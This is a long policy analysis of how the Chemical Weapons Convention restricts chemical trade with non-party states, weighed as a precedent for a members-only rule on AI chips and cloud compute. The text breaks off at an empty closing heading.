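# Trade restrictions on non-parties: from the Chemical Weapons Convention to AI chips and cloud access

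## What the chemical treaty does and why it is compared with AI chips

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a 1993 treaty, in force since 29 April 1997, that bans chemical weapons and monitors the civilian chemical industry. It had 193 parties (states that the treaty binds) in July 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and only a few states remain non-parties. Parties may not trade the two more dangerous groups of listed chemicals with non-parties. Before exporting chemicals in a third group to a non-party, they must obtain an end-use certificate, in which its government states in writing who will use the chemicals and for what, and gives an assurance that nobody will pass them on.

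Some writers want an artificial intelligence (AI) agreement to include a similar non-party trade rule, which limits what parties may trade with non-parties. Members would sell advanced AI chips, and in some versions rent out large-scale computing, only to other members. An outside state could get access by joining and accepting the agreement's safety rules and monitoring. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developed one version, called the "Secure Chips Agreement". Its main model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the paper uses the chemical treaty mostly as an example of rigorous inspection. But the chemical treaty is the clearer precedent for the trade rule, because its restriction on the most dangerous chemicals depends only on membership.

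### A weapons treaty that reaches into ordinary trade

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Departments of State and Commerce's *Article I General Obligations*, commits each party never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has. It also bars parties from transferring such weapons "to anyone", inside the treaty or outside it. Because this already covers finished weapons, the separate rule on trade with non-parties is for chemicals not yet made into weapons.

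The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty. For most of its history, its largest job was to monitor states as they destroyed what they had declared, a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons and 97 production facilities in 14 states, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. With that work nearly over, the organisation gives more of its attention to industry. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 states during 2025. Of these, 130 were at plants in a catch-all category for general chemical production, which do not resemble weapons factories. The organisation plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though the Director-General warned that rising costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the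 2026 programme.

Inspectors visit such plants because of how the treaty defines a weapon. As the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, a toxic chemical, or a precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Many of these chemicals have ordinary uses. PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* notes that thiodiglycol is an ingredient of pen ink and a precursor of mustard agent. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by Rautenbach and Kumar of the OPCW's staff, also mentions its use in textile dyeing, along with phosgene in plastics and triethanolamine in cosmetics and cement. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, but armed groups and governments have used it as a weapon.

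Under the treaty, a drum of thiodiglycol counts as a dye ingredient or a weapon depending on what its owner intends to do with it, which a customs officer cannot determine by inspecting the drum. The treaty therefore relies on things that officials can check. It sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by their risk and the extent of their civilian use, and it requires parties to declare what they produce and trade. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes how inspectors then visit plants to confirm that the declarations are complete and accurate. Parties must also make chemical weapons work a crime under their own laws.

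An official can also check whether the buyer's country is a party to the treaty. A party has promised not to make chemical weapons, and inspectors can check whether it is keeping that promise, whereas an exporter selling to a non-party has only the buyer's word. Membership does not guarantee that a government is honest. Syria joined in 2013, and the Director-General's 2026 statement still lists 19 unresolved issues in Syria's declarations, some involving large quantities of possibly undeclared agents and munitions. Membership is therefore a rough proxy for safety, and a trade rule that relies on it can be no more reliable than the treaty's inspections.

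### What AI chips are and how people use them

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models in data centres. The H100, made by the US company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and is the common standard for comparing chips. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing the maximum number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second.

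Training frontier models, the most capable of their day, takes a very large number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Later models have probably used more. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that rate, the Grok 4 run would take one chip about 16,000 years, or 100,000 chips about two months if they all ran at peak speed without pause, which they never do.

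AI data centres have also grown. The largest in Epoch AI's records had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as having the most power by November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

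The company that trains a model often does not own the chips. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. Oracle owns a site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, and Epoch AI lists the Emirati firm G42 as the owner of a site in the United Arab Emirates and OpenAI as its user. Using chips in another place over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud provider, is called remote access. It lets a customer buy compute, the processing capacity available for training or running AI models, without possessing a chip.

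Remote access to chips matters a great deal for a trade rule, and chemistry offers no close parallel. A state that wants mustard agent needs the precursors or the finished agent on its own soil, and at some point a physical substance has to cross a border. A company in a non-party state could rent chips in a member state, train a model there and download the result as a file. A rule that covered only shipments of chips would miss this. Rental has one advantage for enforcement, because the chips stay where an inspector can reach them and the owner can cut the customer off, whereas a supplier has no such control over chemicals it has already shipped.

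Chips are also like chemicals in that most of the trade isn't what people are worried about. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. Google and Meta also build large models, so the share used for frontier work is higher than these figures suggest. But much of the remainder does other commercial work, and a members-only rule would affect that work too unless it exempted small purchases.

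### The few firms that make the chips

The strongest reason to think a chemical-style rule could work for AI is that the supply chain is very narrow. Nvidia supplied about 65.5 per cent of the AI computing capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came next with about a third of Nvidia's volume, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei were far behind.

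Most of these firms design chips and pay another company, usually TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture them. Across all chips, TSMC earned 69.9 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Its share of the most advanced chips is higher, at around nine-tenths. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 5.9 per cent of the contract market and China's SMIC had 5.4 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC keeps raising its prices, which Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* attributes to customers having no alternative of comparable volume and yield (the share of chips that come out working).

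Chipmakers also depend on a few suppliers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each of the dual-use goods under international control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could in principle run a members-only chip rule. The chemical industry is much more dispersed, and the OPCW needed to visit 39 states in one year to inspect only a sample of it.

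Ownership of finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If a rule on renting out compute were introduced, most of the companies it covered would be American.

It is harder to say how long this concentration will last. Belfield wrote in 2024 that it seemed unlikely to change for the foreseeable future, given the decades and trillions of dollars that went into it. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) points out that Intel and Samsung have since brought out chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation ahead of TSMC. Both companies are in countries that already belong to the group of suppliers. Huawei matters more because it is outside that group. Its chips made up only about 3 per cent of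 the capacity in Voronoi's count, but they are on sale, and how well a members-only rule works depends heavily on how good and how plentiful they become.

### Export controls, which need no treaty

When so few countries make a good, they can withhold it without a treaty, and the United States has done so with AI chips since October 2022. It uses export controls, which are national rules requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Officials can refuse a licence or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules. Much of its work concerns diversion, in which a controlled good is passed to a user or country that was not allowed to receive it. For example, a front company diverts chips when it orders them for one country and ships them on to another.

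One government's export controls fail if exporters in another country fill the order. To prevent this, some governments coordinate their controls through supplier groups, without a binding treaty. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and other groups cover nuclear goods, missiles and conventional arms.

A supplier group and a non-party trade rule can keep the same goods from the same country, but the trade rule specifies in the treaty text how that country can get them, which is to join and keep the obligations. A government licensing exports under export controls need not set fixed conditions. Belfield uses this difference to answer the objection that a chip agreement would antagonise China, since the controls in force in 2024 cut China off and an agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

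### Denial and inducement

A trade restriction on non-parties can have two aims, denial (keeping a dangerous good from outsiders) and inducement (giving outsiders a reason to join). Rautenbach and Kumar credit the CWC's trade measures with both, writing that they have "effectively contributed" to preventing proliferation and to promoting universal adherence. They work for the OPCW, which may incline them to this view. Their claim also combines two effects that need different evidence, because a rule could keep precursors from a hostile state for decades without persuading any government to sign.

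The aims can also conflict. If suppliers refuse to sell chips to a country whatever it signs, denial is as strong as they can make it, but the country has no inducement to join. It then makes sense for the country to build its own chip industry, which in time weakens denial too. If suppliers instead offer chips to any state that joins, the inducement is real, but denial is weaker because a state could join, import all the chips it can and then leave.

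The size of that risk depends on the good being restricted. Belfield argues that AI chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months, so a state that left would soon fall behind. That seems right for a state competing at the frontier. The argument is weaker for a state content with last year's capability, and it does not apply to chipmaking machines, which remain productive for many years.

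Both aims fail if outsiders can buy the good elsewhere, because they still get it and lose nothing by staying out. Only inducement fails if outsiders have little interest in the good, as is probably true of a small state with no chemical industry or no plans for large data centres. The arrangement also makes sense only if joining reduces the danger. Joining the CWC does, because a new party gives up chemical weapons and lets inspectors in, which makes it safer to sell it precursors. An AI agreement would need obligations of similar weight, and a way to check them, before an exporter could infer much from membership.

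The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), related ozone and nuclear agreements, and the recent controls on chips provide evidence on three questions about the AI proposal. One is whether restricting trade with non-parties leads states to join. The CWC's nearly universal membership is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because states join treaties for many reasons and the trade rule may have persuaded only a few of them.

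Another question is how the rule would fit with national export controls. If a state joined an AI agreement but still needed a licence that BIS could refuse, membership would be worth much less than promised in the treaty. If the agreement removed licensing between members, the supplying governments would be trusting its inspectors with a decision they now make themselves.

The last question is whether the rule discriminates unfairly. Belfield expects critics to make the same complaint they make about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that could resent losing access. Defenders can reply that any state may join on the same terms. But the states that make the chips would have the most say over those terms and would never face the threat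 of being cut off.

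## The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on trade with non-parties

The trade rules are in the treaty's Verification Annex, which also governs declarations and inspections. Part VI of the annex covers Schedule 1, Part VII covers Schedule 2 and Part VIII covers Schedule 3. The annex uses "transfer" for both imports and exports, and its rules become looser from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3.

### Schedule 1: small amounts, between parties only

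Schedule 1 lists the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas, the natural poisons ricin and saxitoxin, and a few precursors one step away from a finished agent. Under Part VI of the treaty (OPCW edition), a party may send these chemicals only to another party, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. The quantity must suit the purpose. For these purposes, a party may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

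The receiving state may not pass the chemicals on to a third state, even one that is also a party. Both governments must notify the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, at least 30 days before the transfer, and both must report it again in an annual declaration. The only exception to the notice period is that a party sending 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use can give notice as late as the time of transfer.

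Part VI also bars parties from producing, acquiring, keeping or using Schedule 1 chemicals outside the territory of parties. Without that clause, a government could obey the transfer rule and still run a laboratory in a non-party state. An AI agreement would need a similar rule to cover companies from member states that build data centres in non-party states with chips from non-party suppliers.

### Schedule 2: three years of certificates, then a ban

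Schedule 2 includes precursors such as thiodiglycol and arsenic trichloride, and a few toxic chemicals such as BZ, which incapacitates people. Paragraph 31 of Part VII, as printed in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, provides that these chemicals "shall only be transferred to or received from States Parties". The ban covers member states' imports as well as their exports, so a non-party loses its suppliers in those states and, if it makes Schedule 2 chemicals itself, its customers there too.

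The ban took effect on 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty entered into force. Until then, a party could export Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party if it obtained an end-use certificate from the recipient state. The certificate had to state:

- that the recipient will use the chemicals only for purposes the treaty allows
- that nobody will re-transfer them
- their types and quantities
- their end-use or end-uses
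- the name and address of each end-user

Under the annex, this certificate comes from the state, so a false one is a false statement by a government, not only by a company. Lying therefore presumably has more serious consequences, though the annex sets no penalty for it.

Trading firms were an early problem because they import chemicals that others will use. The OPCW's *Paragraph 32 of Part VII and Paragraph 26 of Part VIII* (1998), a decision by the member states, required the trader to name the actual end-users before the exporting government authorised the transfer. Chips raise the same problem because they often pass through distributors and server builders before they reach a data centre.

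Whatever the negotiators intended by the delay, it gave outside governments three years' notice that they would lose access unless they joined.

### Schedule 3: certificates with no end date

The certificate requirement is permanent for Schedule 3 chemicals, which include phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and triethanolamine. Part VIII of the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the same five statements that Part VII required for Schedule 2 during the interim years. The requirement covers only exports to non-parties, so a party may buy Schedule 3 chemicals from a non-party without a certificate.

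Part VIII obliges the exporting party to adopt "the necessary measures" to ensure that the buyer uses the chemicals only for permitted purposes. The certificate is the minimum measure, and a cautious exporter can ask for more or refuse the sale. OPCW inspectors have no routine access to plants in a non-party state, so an exporting government that wants to check a certificate has to rely on its own diplomats, its intelligence services or the buyer's goodwill.

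### Why the treaty treats the lists differently

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria for each schedule. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that come very close to being weapons, and that have little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a "significant risk", but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals also pose a risk, and industry may make them in large quantities.

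The schedules reflect industrial demand as well as danger. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and a history of use as a weapon is one of the criteria for Schedule 1, but phosgene is in Schedule 3 because plastics makers need large amounts of it. The treaty bans trade with non-parties where a ban costs industry little, and requires only a written assurance where a ban would be expensive.

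The treaty's scheme is a poor precedent for a ban on selling AI chips to non-parties. So many of these chips do ordinary commercial work that, by the treaty's own criteria, they look more like a Schedule 3 chemical than a Schedule 2 one. Exports to non-parties would then require end-use certificates but would not be banned. A proponent of a members-only chip rule can answer that the potential harm is greater, or that a written assurance gives less protection when the buyer can repurpose the chip in an afternoon. Either argument may be right, but it goes beyond the chemical precedent.

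### Exemptions for weak mixtures and packaged goods

Read literally, the Schedule 2 ban would have stopped a box of pens if the ink contained thiodiglycol. On 17 May 2000, less than three weeks after the ban took effect, the Conference of the States Parties (the meeting of all members) adopted decision C-V/DEC.16, published as the OPCW's *Implementation of Restrictions on Transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2000). It lifts the ban for three kinds of product:

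- products with 1 per cent or less of a chemical from part A of Schedule 2, which lists the toxic chemicals
- products with 10 per cent or less of a chemical from part B, which lists the precursors
- consumer goods packaged for retail sale for personal use, or packaged for individual use

The decision postponed rules on Schedule 3 chemicals to the following year. The OPCW's *Provisions on Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to States Not Party* (2001) waived the certificate for products containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical and for the same packaged goods. Any party could still apply stricter rules.

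These limits differ from the ones that decide what a party must declare to the OPCW. Parties need not declare mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 precursor. Sending a non-party a liquid with 20 per cent thiodiglycol, for example, is illegal, but no party has to declare the shipment, so the OPCW's trade data would not show it.

### The review of Schedule 3

The negotiators left open whether certificates would be enough for Schedule 3. Paragraph 27 of Part VIII required the Conference to consider, five years after entry into force, whether "other measures" were needed for these exports. The five years ended on 29 April 2002. In its 2001 decision, the Conference asked the 41-member Executive Council to study the question and report to the next session.

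The treaty text left room for a ban on Schedule 3 exports to non-parties, but none followed, even though the number of non-parties had shrunk and a ban would therefore have cost exporters less. Rautenbach and Kumar, writing more than twenty years later, describe these exports as allowed with the same five-part certificate. They also cite the treaty's 2013 review conference, which recalled prohibitions on trade with non-parties for Schedules 1 and 2 only.

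In the preamble to its 2001 decision, the Conference credited the trade measures with an "effective contribution" to preventing proliferation and promoting universal adherence, almost the same words that Rautenbach and Kumar use. The Conference adopted that wording about a year after the Schedule 2 ban began, and the decision gives no evidence for it, which affects how much weight the claim deserves.

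### One exporter, two chemicals, two years

Suppose a company in a member state sells undiluted thiodiglycol (Schedule 2) and undiluted triethanolamine (Schedule 3). It has one customer in another member state and one in a non-party state, and each wants both chemicals for ordinary industrial use. The treaty's rules for the four sales are as follows.

| Sale | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol to a party | Allowed, no certificate | Allowed, no certificate |
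| Thiodiglycol to a non-party | Allowed with an end-use certificate | Banned |
| Triethanolamine to a party | Allowed, no certificate | Allowed, no certificate |
| Triethanolamine to a non-party | Allowed with an end-use certificate | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

Only the sale of thiodiglycol to the non-party changes. In 2001 the company could still have sent that customer a dye preparation with 8 per cent thiodiglycol, or retail packs of pens. From 17 May 2001 it could also have sent a cosmetic base with 25 per cent triethanolamine without asking for a certificate. If the customer's government had joined the treaty in 1999, the company could have kept selling it pure thiodiglycol and stopped collecting certificates.

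### How the United States turned the rules into law

A treaty binds governments, which must then bind their own companies. O'Donnell, a Commerce Department official, points out in the talk *United States of America Implementation of Transfers Regime under Article VI* that the treaty does not require export licences. The United States chose to enforce the bans through its existing licensing system, by requiring a licence and then refusing it.

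Section 742.18 of the US export regulations, *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)* (eCFR), requires a company to get a licence to export a Schedule 2 chemical to a non-party, and BIS "generally" denies such applications. The same rule applies to Schedule 3 chemicals unless the company first obtains an end-use certificate from the importing government. Exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to parties need neither a licence nor a certificate on treaty grounds, but they may need a licence for other reasons, including separate US controls on chemical precursors.

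Part 745, *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements* (eCFR), sets out the procedure. The importing country's foreign ministry, or another agency the government designates, issues the certificate. One certificate can cover many shipments to the same buyer, up to a stated total. The exporter must have the certificate before shipping and must send BIS a copy no later than seven days after export. In practice, the company checks the certificate before shipping and officials review it afterwards. For Schedule 1 chemicals, companies must notify BIS 45 days before export, which leaves the government time to meet the treaty's 30-day deadline.

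The Commerce Department first issued Part 745 in May 1999, two years after the treaty took effect. An American company making the 1998 sales in the example would not have found these instructions in the regulations, although the treaty already required the certificates.

The regulations name certificate-issuing agencies for only two places, Israel and Taiwan. Taiwan's disputed statehood keeps it out of the treaty, but any chip agreement would depend on TSMC, which is based there.

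O'Donnell's talk, from about 2004, gives rare detail on enforcement. The department had more than 200 certificates on file, compared exports with the quantities on each, and had referred 10 companies for administrative action or civil penalties. O'Donnell did not describe what those companies had done.

The treaty covers chemicals but not the equipment or technical data for making them. US rules go further by also requiring a licence to export technology for producing four chemicals, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, to non-parties other than Israel and Taiwan. An AI agreement that copied only the treaty's approach would restrict finished chips but not chipmaking machines or designs.

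If an American company sells triethanolamine to a party and the buyer resells it to a non-party, US law does not require a certificate on treaty grounds. It leaves that to the reselling country, which may not have the necessary law. In a 2012 report for the seventeenth session of the Conference, the OPCW counted 117 parties, or 62 per cent, that legally required the Schedule 3 certificate. Only 108, fewer than six in ten, had fully written the Schedule 2 ban into law, twelve years after it took effect.

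The position has since improved. The OPCW (2024) counted 138 parties with full prohibitions covering scheduled chemicals, and between 132 and 135 with full rules on reporting transfers, depending on the schedule. Many of the other parties probably trade few such chemicals. But a trading company or free port can operate in a country with no chemical plants, and someone trying to evade the rule would look for a party with weak laws.

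### Why declared imports and exports disagree

Every party declares each year how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each country. The Secretariat compares the exporter's figure with the importer's and writes to both governments if the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1 kilogram for BZ, 100 kilograms for other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, 1 tonne for Schedule 2 precursors and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

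The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists mostly mundane causes for mismatches between declared exports and imports. Officials enter litres instead of kilograms. They write "1,500 tonnes", which means 1.5 tonnes in countries that use a decimal comma. They count the full weight of a mixture instead of the weight of the chemical in it, or name a country that the cargo only passed through. The host government may not know about goods in a free port. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January produces two discrepancies, because the exporter declares it in one year and the importer in the next.

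Exporting and importing states can declare different amounts for the same trade even when everyone follows the national reporting rules. Some governments collect data on every shipment, while others ask only about large ones. The Belgian region of Wallonia asks for declarations starting at 500 kilograms per product and country, according to Wallonie's *Schedule 3 products*, while the treaty's threshold is 30 tonnes. Declarations can also differ when two countries have identical rules. In one of the OPCW's examples, both governments apply the 1-tonne threshold for a Schedule 2 precursor to each company separately and ignore companies below it. The trade is split differently among firms on each side, so the exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state declares 2.6.

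Another of the OPCW's examples shows how much the comparison can miss. One state declares exports of 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, and its partner declares imports of 20 tonnes, a gap of 35 tonnes. The exporter checks its records and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were triethanolamine. The remaining gap of 15 tonnes is still unexplained, but the Secretariat no longer counts it as a discrepancy because it is below the 30-tonne limit.

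CBW Events, which reported daily from the 2013 review conference, recorded that "significant mismatches" remained, and Rautenbach and Kumar still call the discrepancies a "long-standing issue". Most of them come from clerical habits, so they are poor evidence of diversion. They also make real diversion harder to spot, because a missing shipment looks much like a clerical error.

The method does not work for sales to non-parties. A party declares its Schedule 3 exports to a non-party, but the non-party declares nothing to the OPCW, so the Secretariat has no second figure to compare with the exporter's. It can therefore check trade only between parties, which already accept inspections.

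### Physical movement as the test

Part of the confusion arose because the treaty defines production, processing and consumption, but for its first decade the parties had no agreed meaning for "import" and "export". The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008) define an export as the physical movement of a scheduled chemical out of one state's territory, or any other place under its jurisdiction or control, into another's. An import is the same movement from the receiving state's perspective.

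States do not declare transit, even if the cargo changes ships or waits in a warehouse along the way. The exporting state names the intended destination, and the importing state names the place of dispatch, regardless of where the chemical was made. If a German-made chemical leaves a Dutch warehouse for Indonesia and changes ships in Singapore, the Netherlands declares an export to Indonesia, and Indonesia declares an import from the Netherlands. Germany and Singapore declare nothing for that journey.

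The definition is voluntary and applies only to declarations, so it does not settle what "transferred" means in the bans. If an AI agreement defined exports the same way, remote access to chips would not count as an export, because no chip crosses a border.

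## How far trade restrictions brought states into the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 87 parties when it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It had 132 three years later, when the ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-parties began, according to Chou and Liu's *Controls on Trade in Chemicals*, a client note from a Taiwanese law firm. It now has 193. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) lists four states still outside. Israel signed in January 1993 but has not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified.

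Both the member states and Rautenbach and Kumar have credited the trade rules with helping the convention's membership grow, but neither offered evidence. The evidence that does exist comes mostly from one country.

### When states joined

If the trade ban persuaded governments to join, they should have joined faster during the three years' notice before it took effect in April 2000. The table compares that period with the years before and after it.

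| Period | Parties at the end | Joined in the period | Share of outside states joining per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 to April 1997 | 87 | 87 | 13% |
| April 1997 to April 2000 | 132 | 45 | 16% |
| April 2000 to April 2002 | 145 | 13 | 11% |
| April 2002 to October 2013 | 189 | 44 | 15% |

The count for 2002 comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). The count for 2013 is based on the OPCW's *Non-Member States*, an archived list of the seven states then outside the convention, plus the State of Palestine, which joined in 2018. The last column is an average that treats today's 197 states as if they had all existed since 1993, though a few did not.

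States joined slightly faster during the notice period than at other times, as the trade explanation predicts. But the treaty also came into force at the start of that period and gained a permanent staff to urge governments to join, which could also explain the difference. The rate fell when the ban took effect, perhaps because the states that cared about the trade had already joined. But it recovered after 2002, when the treaty's trade rules were no stricter than before. These figures are consistent with a small effect but give little support to a large one.

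A more striking rush came earlier, in the days before the treaty entered into force. The United States was the 75th state to ratify, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing, and the Senate approved the treaty only on 24 April 1997. About a dozen more states therefore ratified in those few days. China ratified on 25 April. The Schedule 2 ban was still three years away, so these governments more likely wanted to be founding members with a say in the first decisions.

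The Arms Control Association publishes the dates when individual countries joined, but it's hard to infer their motives from timing. Azerbaijan may have been responding to the deadline when it ratified on 29 February 2000, two months before the ban began, but the date alone doesn't prove it. Afghanistan and Andorra joined in 2003, Antigua and Barbuda in 2005 and Angola in 2015. None of them is a big buyer of chemical precursors, so the ban probably had little influence on their decisions. In all, 61 of the 193 parties joined after the ban began.

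### The American campaign of 1997

The United States is the best-documented case. The trade rule was partly an American idea, and American officials described it as a way to push states into the treaty. Senator Joseph Biden told a hearing on 15 April 1997, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), that the United States had insisted on these sanctions under Presidents Reagan and Bush. His written statement said their purpose was "to punish countries that do not ratify". The White House's *Industry strongly supports CWC* warned that restrictions meant to put pressure on "rogue states" would fall on American companies if the Senate rejected the treaty.

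The White House said $600 million a year in sales was at risk, a figure it attributed to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body for the larger American producers. At the hearing, Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, pointed out that the association had first described the $600 million as lost exports and in March had given an upper bound of $227 million. Frederick Webber, the association's president, corrected the record, saying the best estimate was $500 million to $600 million of trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, counting both imports and exports.

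Even the highest estimate of the losses was small relative to the industry's exports. Webber put those exports at more than $60 billion a year, so $600 million was about 1 per cent of them and $227 million was under 0.4 per cent. He called the estimate the "tip of the iceberg" but gave no figure for further losses. The losses would not have begun immediately, because until April 2000 parties could still have sold Schedule 2 chemicals to American buyers who provided an end-use certificate.

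Helms also said that more than half of the association's figure came from one product, the pesticide amiton, and that American firms sold it almost entirely to countries that had not ratified. Webber did not have the numbers to answer. Neither man pointed out that amiton is in Schedule 2, so joining the treaty would itself have ended those sales to non-parties from 2000, while staying out would have protected them. If Helms was right, the threat was therefore even weaker. A state deciding whether to join has to compare the trade with members it would lose by staying out with the trade with non-parties it would lose by joining, and the $600 million covered only the first.

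The industry itself stressed reasons other than trade. In a letter to the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, the association's board described the treaty as an extension of existing US policy that would make other countries do what the United States already did. The letter didn't mention lost sales. Webber testified that the association had worked on the treaty for close to 20 years. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the treaty, suggested in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the industry hoped to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran, and noted that the industry's exports would face stricter limits if the United States stayed out. Critics of the treaty thus agreed that the trade rule gave the companies a reason to want ratification.

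The prospect of lost sales may have changed the result. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. The treaty needed 67, so eight senators switching sides would have defeated it. The chemical industry employed more than a million people and could plausibly have swayed eight senators, and it would probably have lobbied less if it had had no stake in the outcome. But no senator at the hearing said that lost sales would decide their vote. Chuck Hagel, a Republican who was then undecided, said that commerce mattered much less to him than national security.

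The American record therefore documents the intention behind the rule, the lobbying and the disputed estimate, but the claim that the rule won the vote is an inference. By then, American presidents had proposed and signed the treaty, and the country had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons.

### Other reasons to join

Support for banning chemical weapons was already broad before any trade restriction applied. *A Balance Between Obligations and the Needs of States Parties*, a US fact sheet from December 1996, records that 145 countries co-sponsored the United Nations resolution endorsing the treaty in November 1992, and that 130 signed it in Paris the following January. Those governments knew what was in the trade articles, so trade may have influenced some of them. But the co-sponsors equalled three-quarters of the treaty's present membership, and the decision whether to co-sponsor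 had no effect on a country's trade. Most states had no chemical weapons and gave up little by promising never to have any.

Many of these governments were simply slow to ratify, often because they had a crowded parliamentary timetable or lacked officials to draft the laws. The OPCW could help with that. In October 2003 its Executive Council adopted an action plan on universality, the OPCW's term for getting every state to join. Under the plan, staff keep in touch with embassies, invite non-member governments to meetings as observers and support them through ratification. Member states press the same governments through their own diplomats. Joining also brings benefits, such as training and help against a chemical attack.

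The OPCW report for 2025 describes this work in some detail but does not mention the trade rules. By then only four states had not joined, and trade may not have been worth raising with them, so the omission is weak evidence about whether trade mattered in 2003. The larger problem is that the ban and the action plan operated together for most of the years in which the last 48 states joined, so membership counts can't show how much each contributed.

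Syria is the only state whose late accession has a well-known cause, which was the threat of force. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack in the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria acceded on 14 September. Syria had by then stayed out through thirteen years of the Schedule 2 ban, which is the clearest evidence that a government that wants chemical weapons will accept the loss of trade.

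### The biological treaty, which has no trade ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, offers a rough comparison. It forbids parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but it does not restrict ordinary trade in biological materials with non-parties. When Angola became the 192nd party to the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2015, the biological treaty had 173 parties, according to The Trench's *becoming the largest weapon control treaty*. That number has since passed 185.

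The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a weapons treaty can get most of the world to join without a trade ban. In 2015 it had 19 fewer members than the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the trade ban explained that whole gap, it would account for about a tenth of the chemical treaty's members. The biological treaty has since closed more than half of the gap without adding a ban.

The chemical treaty grew much faster than the biological treaty, reaching 192 parties 18 years after it entered into force, while the biological treaty took 40 years to reach 173. Its members also have heavier obligations, since they must submit declarations and admit inspectors, whereas the biological treaty has no inspectors. The trade rule is one possible reason that states joined the chemical treaty faster despite these obligations.

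But the biological treaty spent its first fifteen years in the Cold War, and its support unit today has only a few people, while the OPCW has hundreds of staff and an annual budget for outreach. Crediting the trade ban with the whole difference in membership between the two treaties would therefore be misleading.

The ban may have sped states up more than it changed which of them eventually joined.

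### Which states the rule could move

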